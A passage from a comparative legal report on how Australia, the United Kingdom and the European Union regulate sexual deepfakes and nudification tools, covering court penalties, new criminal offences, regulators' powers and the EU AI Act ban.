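| Ignoring the removal notice for 175 days | A$26,323,500 | A$20,000 |
| Ignoring the remedial direction for 175 days | A$26,323,500 | A$20,000 |
| Total | A$54,164,500 | A$343,500 |

The Commissioner had asked for between A$400,000 and A$450,000, after a 20% discount for cooperation and a 50% reduction to keep the total proportionate. Justice Longbottom treated deterrence as the aim of a civil penalty, so the sum should be high enough to discourage others but no higher than necessary. The judge set the penalty for each posting before the notice at about 13.5% of its maximum and for each later one at about 25%, because by then Rotondo was defying a law that the Commissioner had drawn to his attention.

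Rotondo argued that the pictures were not defamatory and that he had put them on a pornography site rather than on social media. The judge found both points irrelevant. The judge also rejected the Commissioner's argument that a first case called for a higher penalty, because novelty has no bearing on what will deter others. Rotondo produced no evidence for his claim that he had no money, but the judge accepted that he was not well resourced and that a penalty in the range the Commissioner sought might be oppressive.

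The victims gave no evidence about their losses. The judge inferred distress from their complaints, from Rotondo's admissions and from a report by Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University. One victim had written that she felt violated "even though it is clearly a fake video". Unlike Italian law, the Act does not require that a fake be capable of deceiving people, so her description of the video as clearly fake did not weaken the case.

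Two features of the judgment limit its value as a precedent. Justice Longbottom was independently satisfied that the fakes met the Act's definition of an intimate image, but nobody appeared to argue the opposite, so no Australian court has yet considered Hunt's objection in a contested hearing. The penalties for ignoring the notices were also small, totalling about A$230 for each day of non-compliance, which a commercial website could treat as a running cost.

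### Why the civil case came first

There appears to have been no parallel criminal case over the 12 postings. Queensland police had charged Rotondo under the state's Criminal Code, and the investigating officer gave evidence in the civil proceeding. But the Commissioner's counsel told the court that his arrest and later conviction were for matters unrelated to that proceeding. A conviction over the same postings would have barred the civil penalty.

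The dates may partly explain why the Commissioner acted before any prosecutor, though neither judgment gives a reason. The federal deepfake offence took effect in September 2024, more than a year after the last posting. Earlier federal law covered "private sexual material", and it was doubtful whether that included fakes. Queensland had an offence that covered altered images, but the state's police would have needed to bring a suspect back from abroad. The Commissioner could open a case with a complaint and an email, and had to prove it only on the balance of probabilities.

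The civil regulator acted quickly at first and had the legal power to order removal on its own from May 2023, but the images did not come down until November. They came down then because Rotondo went on holiday to Queensland and cooperated after he was arrested. The Commissioner accepted that without Rotondo's cooperation the images would probably never have been removed.

### The gaps in New South Wales

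In 2025, the New South Wales parliament's research service reported gaps in the state's offences under the Crimes Act 1900. The Act made it an offence to record or distribute an intimate image without consent, with a maximum penalty of three years in prison. Its definition included an image "altered" to appear to show a person's private parts, which covers a nudified photograph but fits poorly when a model generates the whole picture from a text prompt. Making a fake was not an offence, because altering a photograph is not recording a person. The offence also did not cover a cloned voice in a sexual recording, because it applied only to images.

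The federal offence did little to close the gaps in state law. It punishes only transmission over a network, so it does not apply to a person who makes a fake and keeps it. It covers pictures generated entirely by a model, but its wording about what material "depicts" is hard to apply to sound. It therefore filled a gap only for fakes shared online, which state law already covered best.

The New South Wales Parliament responded with the Crimes Amendment (Intimate Images and Audio Material) Act 2025. The Act made it an offence to produce a synthetic intimate image, whether or not the maker shares it. It also extended the existing offences to wholly generated images and to sexual audio, real or fake. It did not criminalise merely keeping a fake of an adult made by someone else, or supplying a nudification tool.

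### Class 1, Class 2 and the classification code

Besides its rules on intimate images, the Online Safety Act contained an online content scheme for material that is harmful regardless of who appears in it. The scheme sorted material by how Australia's film classifiers would rate it. Class 1 was material that the Classification Board had refused to classify or probably would refuse, the Australian equivalent of "objectionable". Class 2 was material that would receive an adults-only rating. The Commissioner could order the removal of Class 1 material hosted anywhere in the world, but of Class 2 material only if the service had a sufficient connection with Australia.

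The test was in the National Classification Code, which the Commonwealth, states and territories agreed on for films, publications and computer games. Under the Code, classifiers refuse to classify material that deals with sex, crime, cruelty or violence in a way that offends the standards of "reasonable adults" badly enough. They also refuse any offensive depiction of a child under 18, whether or not it shows sexual activity. A plain nude of an adult usually fits neither category, so the Code has the same gap as New Zealand's Classification Act.

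Explicit fakes of adults fit the Code awkwardly. Its category for pornography covers "real depictions of actual sexual activity between consenting adults". In a deepfake, the activity may be real, but the person who consented is the performer whose face was replaced. In a wholly generated film, neither the people nor the activity is real. A classifier could reasonably conclude that such a film belongs in no permitted category, or treat it as a simulation and give it a lower rating than real pornography.

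The gap mattered mainly for regulating the companies that supply the tools. It made little difference to someone who wanted a picture removed, because section 75 does not depend on classification. The Commissioner regulated the companies through industry codes and standards built on the two classes, so the strongest case against a nudification service was that it could produce images of children. In September 2025, when eSafety formally warned a British company behind several widely used nudification sites, it relied on the risk of child sexual exploitation material. The company withdrew the sites from Australia that November. eSafety would have found it much harder to act against an identical service with effective safeguards against images of children, even if customers used it to make fake nude images of many adults.

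Delia Rickard, a former head of consumer protection at Australia's competition regulator, led an independent review of the Act. In chapter 9 of her report, she found that the classification code was unsuitable for deciding what content online services must deal with, and that the classification and online safety schemes overlapped. According to a law firm's summary (Baker McKenzie, 2026), the report dates from October 2024 and makes 67 recommendations.

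The way classification works helps explain her finding. Classifiers watch a finished film and weigh its merit and likely audience, whereas a platform must predict what the Board would decide about millions of posts that no classifier has seen. Classifiers apply a Code based on offence to community standards, while online-safety law addresses harm to people. The categories also overlap, so a sexual fake of a 15-year-old could be Class 1 material, an intimate image and cyber-bullying at the same time, with a different complaint process for each.

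### From codes to a duty of care

Rickard's main proposal was a duty on online services to prevent harm instead of waiting for complaints. The government committed to this duty in November 2024, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026), but did not publish its full response to the review until April 2026. Its issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (Australian Government, 2026), followed in May. The paper kept the complaint schemes for individual victims and included image generators among the services that would owe the duty.

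According to a law firm's analysis (Mallesons, 2026), the draft Bill of 8 September 2026 would not only add a duty but also replace both the whole online content scheme, including its industry codes and standards, and the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of non-binding government standards for platforms. The draft based platform regulation on statutory descriptions of serious harm instead of classification, with a separate division for "fake nude material".

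The Bill is now law. The Senate passed it by 36 votes to 23, and the House of Representatives gave its final approval on 25 November by 97 to 43 (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). The government has no majority in the Senate and needed the votes of the Greens, who obtained two changes. The maximum penalty, originally A$109 million, became the greater of that amount and 5% of a company's global revenue, and users gained a right to sue services directly. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes the RMIT University lecturer Tina Popa, who points out that the original plan was about preventing harm and gave people already harmed no dedicated way to claim compensation.

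For a victim of a synthetic intimate image, the new right complements the privacy tort. The tort lets the victim sue the person who misused their likeness, but that person may be anonymous or unable to pay. Under the new Act, the victim can sue the service whose design or operation contributed to the harm, which usually has more money. Courts have not yet considered how easily a victim could prove that a platform's design, rather than a malicious user, caused the injury.

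In 2025 the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced a plan to ban nudification tools, according to The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban*. The Act lets the Commissioner order the removal or blocking of any app or site "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nudes. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reported that these powers were in effect by early December. The consultation draft also proposed powers to make app stores and search engines remove such tools, according to Lander & Rogers' *Australia's digital duty of care reforms*.

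This wording combines two of the tests that American states have tried separately, design purpose and actual use. A nudification app described as a general photo editor is still covered if most customers use it to undress people. The word "predominantly" excludes ordinary editing software, but also a large general-purpose image generator that produces thousands of fake nudes among millions of innocent pictures. The Commissioner would have to pursue such a company under the general duty of care instead.

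Blocking also partly addresses the problem that Rotondo exposed. A notice to a foreign operator may have no effect, but Australian internet providers and the large app stores have staff and assets in the country and will normally obey. Blocking does not remove the tool, and determined users can get around it with software that disguises their location. Blocking probably works best on casual users, such as school pupils who find an app through an advertisement.

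The Act may not last in its present form, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. He called it a "blank check for political censorship". The United States ambassador objected that it would burden American companies disproportionately, a question covered by the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports that the opposition's communications spokesperson, Sarah Henderson, complained of undefined concepts of harm. Her criticism applies more to the general duty than to the powers over nudification tools, which have a fairly precise subject.

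Non-sexual deepfakes remain less well covered. A separate Bill, My Face, My Rights, was introduced in the Senate in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. It defines deepfake material by how realistic it is and how it was made, not by sexual content. The 2026 Act is narrower and singles out fake nudes.

### The standard case in Australia

The outcome depends partly on where B lives. In the table, B is an adult living in New South Wales, and the picture is the plain nude of A from the standard case.

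| Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making the picture | State offence since the 2025 reform; no federal offence |
| Keeping it | No separate offence; the Commissioner can direct B to delete it after an unlawful posting |
| Showing it to a friend | State offence of distribution; no federal offence or civil penalty |
| Posting it | State offence, federal offence and civil penalty; A can also sue B |
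| Supplying the web tool | Removal and blocking notices |
| Hosting the forum | Removal notice, with penalties for ignoring it; possible claims under the duty of care |

B did not want to hurt A, which would probably prevent a conviction in New Zealand but makes little difference in Australia. For both the state and the federal offence, it is enough that B knew A had not agreed, or was reckless about whether A had, and the civil penalty does not require even that. Showing the phone to a friend does not use a carriage service, but the New South Wales definition of distributing includes showing an image to someone in person. In a state where making the image is not an offence, B could keep a fake of A for years without breaking the law.

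Posting exposes B to the widest range of penalties. The state offence carries up to three years in prison, and the federal offence carries up to seven because B both made and sent the picture. A prosecutor can charge either offence for the same act, and the Commissioner can seek a civil penalty if B has not already been convicted. A's most useful step is usually to complain to the Commissioner, who can order B to take the picture down within a day. B lives in Australia and would risk a penalty by refusing.

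The forum is much harder to reach. The Commissioner can send it a notice and seek large penalties, but an anonymous operator in a third country may ignore both, as Rotondo did for five months. If B cooperates, the original post may come down, but other users' copies will stay up unless the forum removes them.

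## United Kingdom: making the image is a crime, but the tool may fall outside the regulator's reach

The United Kingdom relies more on criminal law than Australia does. Between 2024 and 2026 it became a crime in England and Wales to share or make a synthetic intimate image, to ask someone else to make one, or to supply software for making them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, separately enforces online services' duties to users across the UK. The two sets of rules are poorly matched, so a person can commit an offence by making such an image with a chatbot whose operator has no duty under online-safety law to prevent it.

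### Seven offences in one Act

Three statutes created the offences, but all seven now sit in the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

| Conduct | In force from | State of mind | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image (section 66B) | 31 January 2024 | No reasonable belief in consent | Six months |
| Sharing it to hurt the person shown | 31 January 2024 | Intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | Two years |
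| Sharing it for sexual gratification | 31 January 2024 | That purpose, and no reasonable belief in consent | Two years |
| Threatening to share it | 31 January 2024 | Intention to make the victim, or someone who knows the victim, fear that the threat is real, or recklessness about it | Two years |
| Creating a fake one (section 66E) | 6 February 2026 | Intentional creation, and no reasonable belief in consent | Six months |
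| Requesting a fake one (section 66F) | 6 February 2026 | Intentional request, and no reasonable belief in consent | Six months |
| Making or supplying a tool (section 66I) | 29 June 2026 | What a reasonable person would think the tool was for | Three years |

For sharing, creating and requesting, the prosecutor must also prove that the person shown did not consent.

Until 2024, an offence created in 2015 required intent to cause distress and excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them, so it did not cover nudified photographs. The Online Safety Act 2023 repealed that offence and inserted section 66B in its place. According to the College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*, the old offence still applies to conduct before 31 January 2024.

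Section 66B removed both obstacles. According to Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*, it applies to a photograph or film that "shows or appears to show" someone in an intimate state, and nudity is enough. Motive matters only for the more serious versions of the offence, so a person who forwards a fake as a joke can be guilty of the basic one. Sharing includes showing someone a picture on a phone.

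### From sharing to making

Section 66B did not cover people who made fakes but kept them to themselves. According to Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law*, Parliament was following the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. The Commission had advised against making it a crime to create an intimate image because it thought the harm came from publication or the fear of it.

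Parliament changed its mind two years later. Section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without their consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they consent. Creating the image is an offence even if nobody else sees it. Parliament thereby accepted that using a person's likeness in this way is wrong in itself, a position the Law Commission had declined to adopt.

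The picture must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person. The offence therefore excludes drawings but covers photorealistic fakes, even if everyone knows they are fake. This condition is stricter than New Zealand's Bill would impose, but looser than Italy's requirement that a fake be able to deceive.

Section 66F of the 2003 Act also makes it an offence to ask for a fake, whether or not anybody makes it and wherever in the world the people who receive the request are. The offence can apply to someone who posts a photograph of a classmate or colleague on a forum and invites others to digitally undress the person, even if the poster has no software and never receives a picture. Both offences allow a defence of reasonable excuse, and only magistrates' courts can try them.

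The government took more than seven months after the Act passed to bring the two offences into force. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* reports accusations that the government was stalling, and attributes the eventual start date to the controversy over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users of the social network X had used to make sexualised pictures of real people.

### The offence aimed at tools

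Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a website, a phone app or a file containing a trained model. Someone can also commit it by adapting a harmless open model for nudification.

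The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the supplier offered the tool for abuse. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the supplier intended that use. Calling an app a photo editor would give its operator little protection if the advertisements showed pictures of undressed women. The British offence has no equivalent to the threshold in the Australian power, which covers tools "predominantly" designed or used to make fake nudes.

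Consent matters only as part of a defence, in which the supplier must prove it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without the subject's consent. This shifts much of the risk to the supplier. The operator of a web service can refuse prompts and check accounts, but the developer of a downloadable model can take precautions only before release, and courts have not yet decided which precautions would be enough.

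It is uncertain whether the offence covers a general-purpose image generator such as Grok. Its operator could argue that nobody would reasonably regard it as a tool for making intimate images. A prosecutor could reply that a service becomes such a tool if its operator advertises it for sexual content or leaves it unchanged after thousands of people have misused it. If the court agreed, the outcome would depend on the defence of reasonable steps.

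The Act also exempts a hosting service that stores a tool for a user, provided the service did not know what the tool was and removed it promptly after finding out. An app store or model-sharing site could therefore lose its protection if it failed to act on a clear warning. Company officers who consent to the offence or connive at it are personally liable, and anyone sentenced to a year or more in prison must register as a sex offender.

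The offence applies to British nationals and companies abroad, so a firm registered in London cannot avoid it by running its servers elsewhere. It does not apply to foreigners abroad, who pose most of the risk in the typical case. Prosecutors might argue that a foreign website supplies its tool in England when a customer there uses it, but they would still need to get the operator into court. Police had little guidance at first, as the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect.

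### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own criminal law, and neither has adopted the creation offence that applies in England and Wales. According to SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, both governments were still considering a similar offence after that one took effect.

Scotland is closer to having a complete set of offences. Its 2016 law forbids disclosing or threatening to disclose an intimate picture, including an altered one, without consent. The offender must intend to cause fear, alarm or distress, or be reckless about doing so. This is harder to prove than the absence of a reasonable belief in consent, but someone who posts a fake nude of a colleague for fun would struggle to show that they had never thought of the risk of distress.

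Northern Ireland's offence, also from 2016, resembles the one that England and Wales have repealed. It requires intent to cause distress and excludes pictures that are sexual only because they were altered. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, describes plans to outlaw creating, requesting, sharing and threatening to share sexual deepfakes of adults. As of late August, the Justice Minister intended to add these offences to the Bill by amendment.

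### How the Online Safety Act decides whether it covers a chatbot

The regulatory part of the Online Safety Act applies throughout the United Kingdom. *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026), says the Act's central requirement is to have systems and processes that keep users safe from illegal content. Parliament wrote those duties for websites that let people post or search for content, and a chatbot may not do either.

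Ofcom (2026) explained in a statement of 3 February that the Act treats chatbots according to what they can do. A chatbot is a "user-to-user" service if people can share its output with other users of the service, and a search service if it searches several websites or databases to answer a question. If it can generate pornography, the rules for providers of pornography may apply. The Act does not regulate a chatbot that does none of these things.

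The Act may cover only some of a service's output, even if the service itself is regulated. The duties about illegal content apply to material that users share with one another or encounter in or through search results. If a chatbot searches the web to answer a question about the news but relies only on its own model to make a picture, the news answer is search content and the picture generally is not.

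The duties also differ by category. A user-to-user or search service must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. For pornography that a chatbot generates in a private exchange, the operator must keep children out through effective age checks. An operator can comply with that rule and still let an adult make a fake nude of a neighbour, because the rule protects viewers rather than the person in the photograph.

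### Why Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok

Grok was available to the public in two forms, and the test applied differently to each. One was an account on X that replied to posts, so the pictures it made appeared among other users' posts. X is plainly a user-to-user service, and Ofcom opened an investigation into it in January 2026. The other was a separate service, also called Grok, where a person interacted only with the chatbot.

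In its February statement, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" by the separate service. It did not say which features the service lacked, but under its general explanation, a picture that the model makes without searching the internet and that is not shared beyond one user is neither user-generated content nor search content. Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks, but that inquiry could not have established whether xAI had done enough to stop its chatbot from undressing people in images.

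The new creation offence took effect three days after the statement. It made the person typing the prompt criminally liable, but the picture still fell outside the categories that create duties for a service. Australia's federal law has the opposite gap, since a regulator can act against a tool but making an image with it is not a federal crime. Under UK privacy law, the Information Commissioner's Office could examine how xAI had used personal data, whichever version of Grok produced the picture.

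### A power that ministers have not yet used

Ministers had already accepted that the Act needed changing. In March, two of them, Hanson and Levitt (2026), acknowledged its "uneven application" to generative AI in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. The government added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill that inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The bill became law on 29 April.

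Section 216A allows a minister to bring AI services under the Act through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, but it does not itself regulate any chatbot. According to the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the regulations could include duties modelled on the existing ones for illegal content, rules on reporting child abuse material, exemptions for some kinds of service, and enforcement powers for Ofcom. They could cover a foreign service if people can use it in the United Kingdom and it poses a material risk of significant harm to users there.

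The government chose this route because it wanted to consult before settling the details and did not want to wait for another Bill, but it gives ministers the power to amend an Act of Parliament. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose. According to the memorandum, however, ministers may use the power only to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit or facilitate certain listed crimes. Even with that limit, ministers can decide which companies to exempt, and Parliament can usually only accept or reject regulations as a whole.

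The restriction to illegal material also leaves a gap. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* points out that chatbots can produce dangerous but legal content, such as some material about self-harm. The restriction matters less for synthetic intimate images, because the 2024 and 2026 offences have made most of them illegal in England and Wales.

The government did not open a consultation on how to use the power until 8 December. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots, and closes on 26 January 2027. The government plans to lay regulations later that year. Until they take effect, the gap that Ofcom described in February 2026 remains open. Some reports in April gave the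 impression that the change had already happened. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reported that the Act required chatbots like Grok to protect users from illegal content.

### When a deepfake is used for blackmail

Sextortion means threatening to release sexual images of someone unless they pay or meet some other demand. With a deepfake, an offender can do this even if the victim has never taken a nude photograph. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026), an article in the journal *Laws*, calls this "synthetic coercion", in which the threat is effective because other people may believe the picture is real. It argues that the law has no settled way to classify such conduct. Several offences can apply to the same message.

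| Offence | What a prosecutor needs | Where it may fail | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening to share an intimate image | A threat, with intention or recklessness about the fear it causes | Rarely, but the demand itself plays no part | Two years |
| Blackmail | An unwarranted demand backed by menaces | The offender must seek money or property, or try to cause its loss | 14 years |
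| Harassment | Conduct on at least two occasions | A single message | Six months, or ten years if the victim fears violence |
| Threatening communication | A message threatening death or serious harm | Humiliation alone does not count, though serious financial loss does | Five years |

Suppose that C makes a fake nude of D and threatens to send it to D's employer unless D pays £500. This fits the offence of blackmail, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years, compared with two years for threatening to share an intimate image. If C instead orders D to stop speaking at public meetings, blackmail fits badly because silence is neither money nor property. The maximum then drops to two years, even though the threat to share and D's fear are the same. A prosecutor in England and Wales could add a charge of creating the image, but this would make little difference to the total sentence.

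The article argues that the law ties protection too closely to genuine images and to publication. This criticism is overstated for England and Wales, where section 66B covers images that only appear to show the victim, and a threat is an offence whether or not the image exists. The criticism is fairer for Northern Ireland. The article's main example is a pornographic deepfake of Cara Hunter, a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly, that circulated during an election campaign. It was unclear which offences applied.

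Because Hunter is a politician, the case also raises the question of satire, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects as expression. The article proposes judging a picture by how it is used. A grotesque sexual caricature may be political comment, whereas a plausible fake used to force a politician out of public life is coercion. Courts could workably apply this distinction to threats, but it helps less when someone publishes a fake without making any demand.

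One proposed reform is a basic strict liability offence, for which prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty state of mind. The case for it is weaker than the case for punishing threats. The article justifies criminal punishment by the coercive use of a fake, not by its falsity, but under strict liability a court could convict someone who coerced nobody and reasonably believed that the subject had agreed. The existing reasonable belief test already prevents careless offenders from relying on an unfounded belief in consent.

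Classification also affects platforms. Under the Online Safety Act, a user-to-user service must reduce the risk that people will use it to commit or facilitate priority offences. These include sharing or threatening to share an intimate image, but the list Parliament passed in 2023 did not include blackmail. A service that treats sextortion as intimate-image abuse therefore has to plan for it, for example by limiting messages from strangers, while one that treats it as blackmail might think it enough to remove messages after a report.

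Moderators usually have less information than prosecutors. From one reported message, they cannot tell whether it is part of a course of harassment, and they may not know whether the attached picture is genuine. Neither fact matters for the intimate-image offence, so it is the easiest to apply from the message alone. But deleting the threat does little once the victim has read it, which is the article's strongest argument for duties that apply before publication.

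### Prosecutions so far

No official count of charges under the creation offence appears to have come out by early December 2026, ten months after it took effect. That is too short for many contested cases, and the offence is hard to detect because there is no complainant when someone makes a picture at home and never shares it. Police will probably find most offenders through another act, such as posting the picture, and may then charge creation as an additional offence.

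One prosecution for sharing shows how long these cases can take. According to *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 2KBW, a woman told police in Hampshire in January 2024 about a website with more than 100 images of her, posted with violent captions. Someone had altered her wedding photographs to show her nude or in lingerie. The defendant, who knew the women he targeted, had gone to prison by July 2026. The creation offence could not have applied, because the images were online two years before it began.

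Cases involving Grok may be harder. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that several police investigations had stalled because officers could not identify suspects, obtain information from X or pursue people overseas. The article is a contributor's summary of the outlet's earlier investigation and gives no total, so how common the problem is remains unclear. The same obstacles delayed the Rotondo case in Australia, and a broader offence does not remove them.

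### The standard case in the United Kingdom

B's liability depends on which part of the country B lives in. The table assumes that B acted after 6 February 2026.

| Act | England and Wales | Scotland | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the picture | Offence | No offence yet | No offence yet |
| Keeping it | No separate offence | No separate offence | No separate offence |
| Showing it to a friend | Offence of sharing | Offence if B was reckless about causing distress | No intimate-image offence |
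| Posting it | Offence of sharing | Offence if B was reckless about causing distress | No intimate-image offence; perhaps a general communications offence |

In England, the lack of evidence that B wanted to hurt A does not make a conviction less likely. B had no reason to believe that A consented, which is enough for the offences of creating, showing and posting the picture. The lack of evidence does limit the sentence, because each of these three offences has a maximum of six months. In Northern Ireland, the same conduct might not lead to a conviction.

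The operator of the web tool may commit the supply offence, but an anonymous foreign operator is unlikely to face trial. If the tool returns the picture only to B and does not search the internet, Ofcom can probably require no more than an age check, which B would pass.

Ofcom has more power over the forum, because the forum's users share pictures with one another. If the forum has links with the United Kingdom, it must deal with illegal content, and the 2026 Act adds a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, as Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes. Ofcom can fine the forum up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site, though it has said it will not do so routinely.

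Ofcom supervises services' systems and does not decide individual complaints, so A cannot ask it to order the removal of a particular picture, as a victim in Australia can ask the eSafety Commissioner to do. A would have to report the picture to the forum, perhaps with help from the Revenge Porn Helpline, and report B to the police.

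## European Union: common rules for platforms, national rules for offenders

The European Union (EU) has no criminal code and no single regulator for online safety. It binds companies through regulations, which apply directly in all 27 member states, and shapes criminal law through directives, which each state must write into its own law by a deadline. Offering a website that generates fake nude images of real people without their consent has therefore been illegal throughout the EU since 2 December 2026, but whether using one is a crime depends on the country.

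### Five layers over one picture

| Layer | What it requires | Who enforces it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Platforms must deal with illegal content; the largest must also assess and reduce the risks of their services | The European Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for the rest | Applies |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone who publishes information about an identifiable person needs a lawful ground | Data-protection authorities and courts | Applies |
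| AI Act | Deepfakes need labels; nobody may offer a tool for making synthetic intimate images | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office | Labels since August, ban since 2 December |
| Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women | Member states must make it a crime to publish certain sexual deepfakes | Police and prosecutors, once national law is in place | States have until 2027 |
| National law | Varies: criminal offences, rights over one's own image | Police, prosecutors and civil courts | Varies |

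The AI Act applies when a company offers software that generates a picture, criminal law usually applies when somebody publishes the picture, and the DSA applies once the picture is on a platform. Complying with one law therefore does little to satisfy another.

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, places or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic". According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), deepfakes have needed a label and AI-generated content has needed machine-readable marks since 2 August 2026. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the marks, Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, and risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Fedorczyk doubts that disclosure deters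 people from making sexual fakes. Even a clearly labelled fake nude of a real person would still need a lawful ground under the GDPR.

The GDPR and the hosting exemption conflict more directly. Under the exemption, a platform can wait until somebody tells it about an illegal picture. The GDPR requires a lawful ground before anyone publishes the picture. If the platform shares that duty, waiting for a complaint is not enough. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed how these two sets of rules interact in its *Russmedia* judgment of December 2025 (C-492/23). A duty to check in advance would help A, whose picture might never appear, but a small forum might comply by refusing all nudity, lawful or not.

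### What the ban on nudification tools covers

The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which mostly postpones and simplifies duties under the AI Act. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had pushed for a ban. According to Koever's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026), the scandal over Grok drew more public attention to the problem than any of the small websites had. Ireland supported a ban in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected from governments, but asked for "careful and appropriate drafting" to avoid unintended consequences. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and companies had until 2 December to adapt.

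The new wording in Article 5 of the AI Act covers systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. Nobody may market or use such a system without the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

According to the regulation's preamble, a provider breaks the ban if it intended the system for such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The second test goes further than the Australian power because it can also cover a general-purpose image generator that people mostly use for innocent pictures. In that case, Koever explains, the ban applies only to the part that generates the forbidden content, so the provider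 need not withdraw the whole generator.

Safeguards might include cleaning training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. OpenAI and Google already block prompts for nude pictures of real people, but Koever notes that users can evade the blocks. Disputes with large companies will probably concern how many failures regulators tolerate.

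Downloadable models are a harder case. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that making developers of open models liable for every misuse would stifle research and leave the market to the largest companies. The legislators took some account of this. What counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system. According to Koever, someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This is sensible, though that person may be anonymous.

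The ban defines intimacy more narrowly than some criminal laws. It does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity. A tool that put A in underwear would probably stay legal, although New Zealand's Bill would make it a crime to create the same picture. The ban also does not cover changing the background of an existing nude, but it does cover making the image more revealing.

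Under the ban, realism means that the face, voice or body is credible, even if the scene is not. A convincing nude of a politician in an absurd setting might deceive nobody, and so might not be a deepfake under the AI Act's own definition, but a tool that made it could still break the ban.

Private users are mostly unaffected, because the ban on use applies to "deployers" who set out to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover B, but it would cover someone who made fake nudes of other people to sell.

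### The first days of the ban

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that the ten sites received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide traffic. Their main safeguard was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. A tool intended for nudity is supposed to be distributed in a way that allows "reliable collection and demonstration of consent", but a checkbox records only the user's claim to have it.

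Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who did not exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Using an invented person avoided using a real person's photograph without consent, but the ban protects identifiable people, so a site could claim that it would have rejected a photograph of a real one. That is hard to believe, but a regulator would need better evidence to impose a large fine. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or creating a legal safe harbour for testers who use pictures donated for the purpose.

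According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent compliance tests involving images of children where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the tester acted with legal authority. This partly provides the legal route that Mai and colleagues could not find in England or the United States, but a developer still has to check whether the country where it runs the tests has such a defence.

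The websites also depend on companies that are easier to reach than their operators. Mantzarlis found that they still relied on Cloudflare and Google, that at least two sent photographs to a model labelled as Alibaba's Qwen, and that the platform behind one was advertising on Meta. On the ban's first day, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Like the British offence of supplying a tool, the ban began before companies and authorities had final guidance.

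### Who acts, and why a company's seat matters

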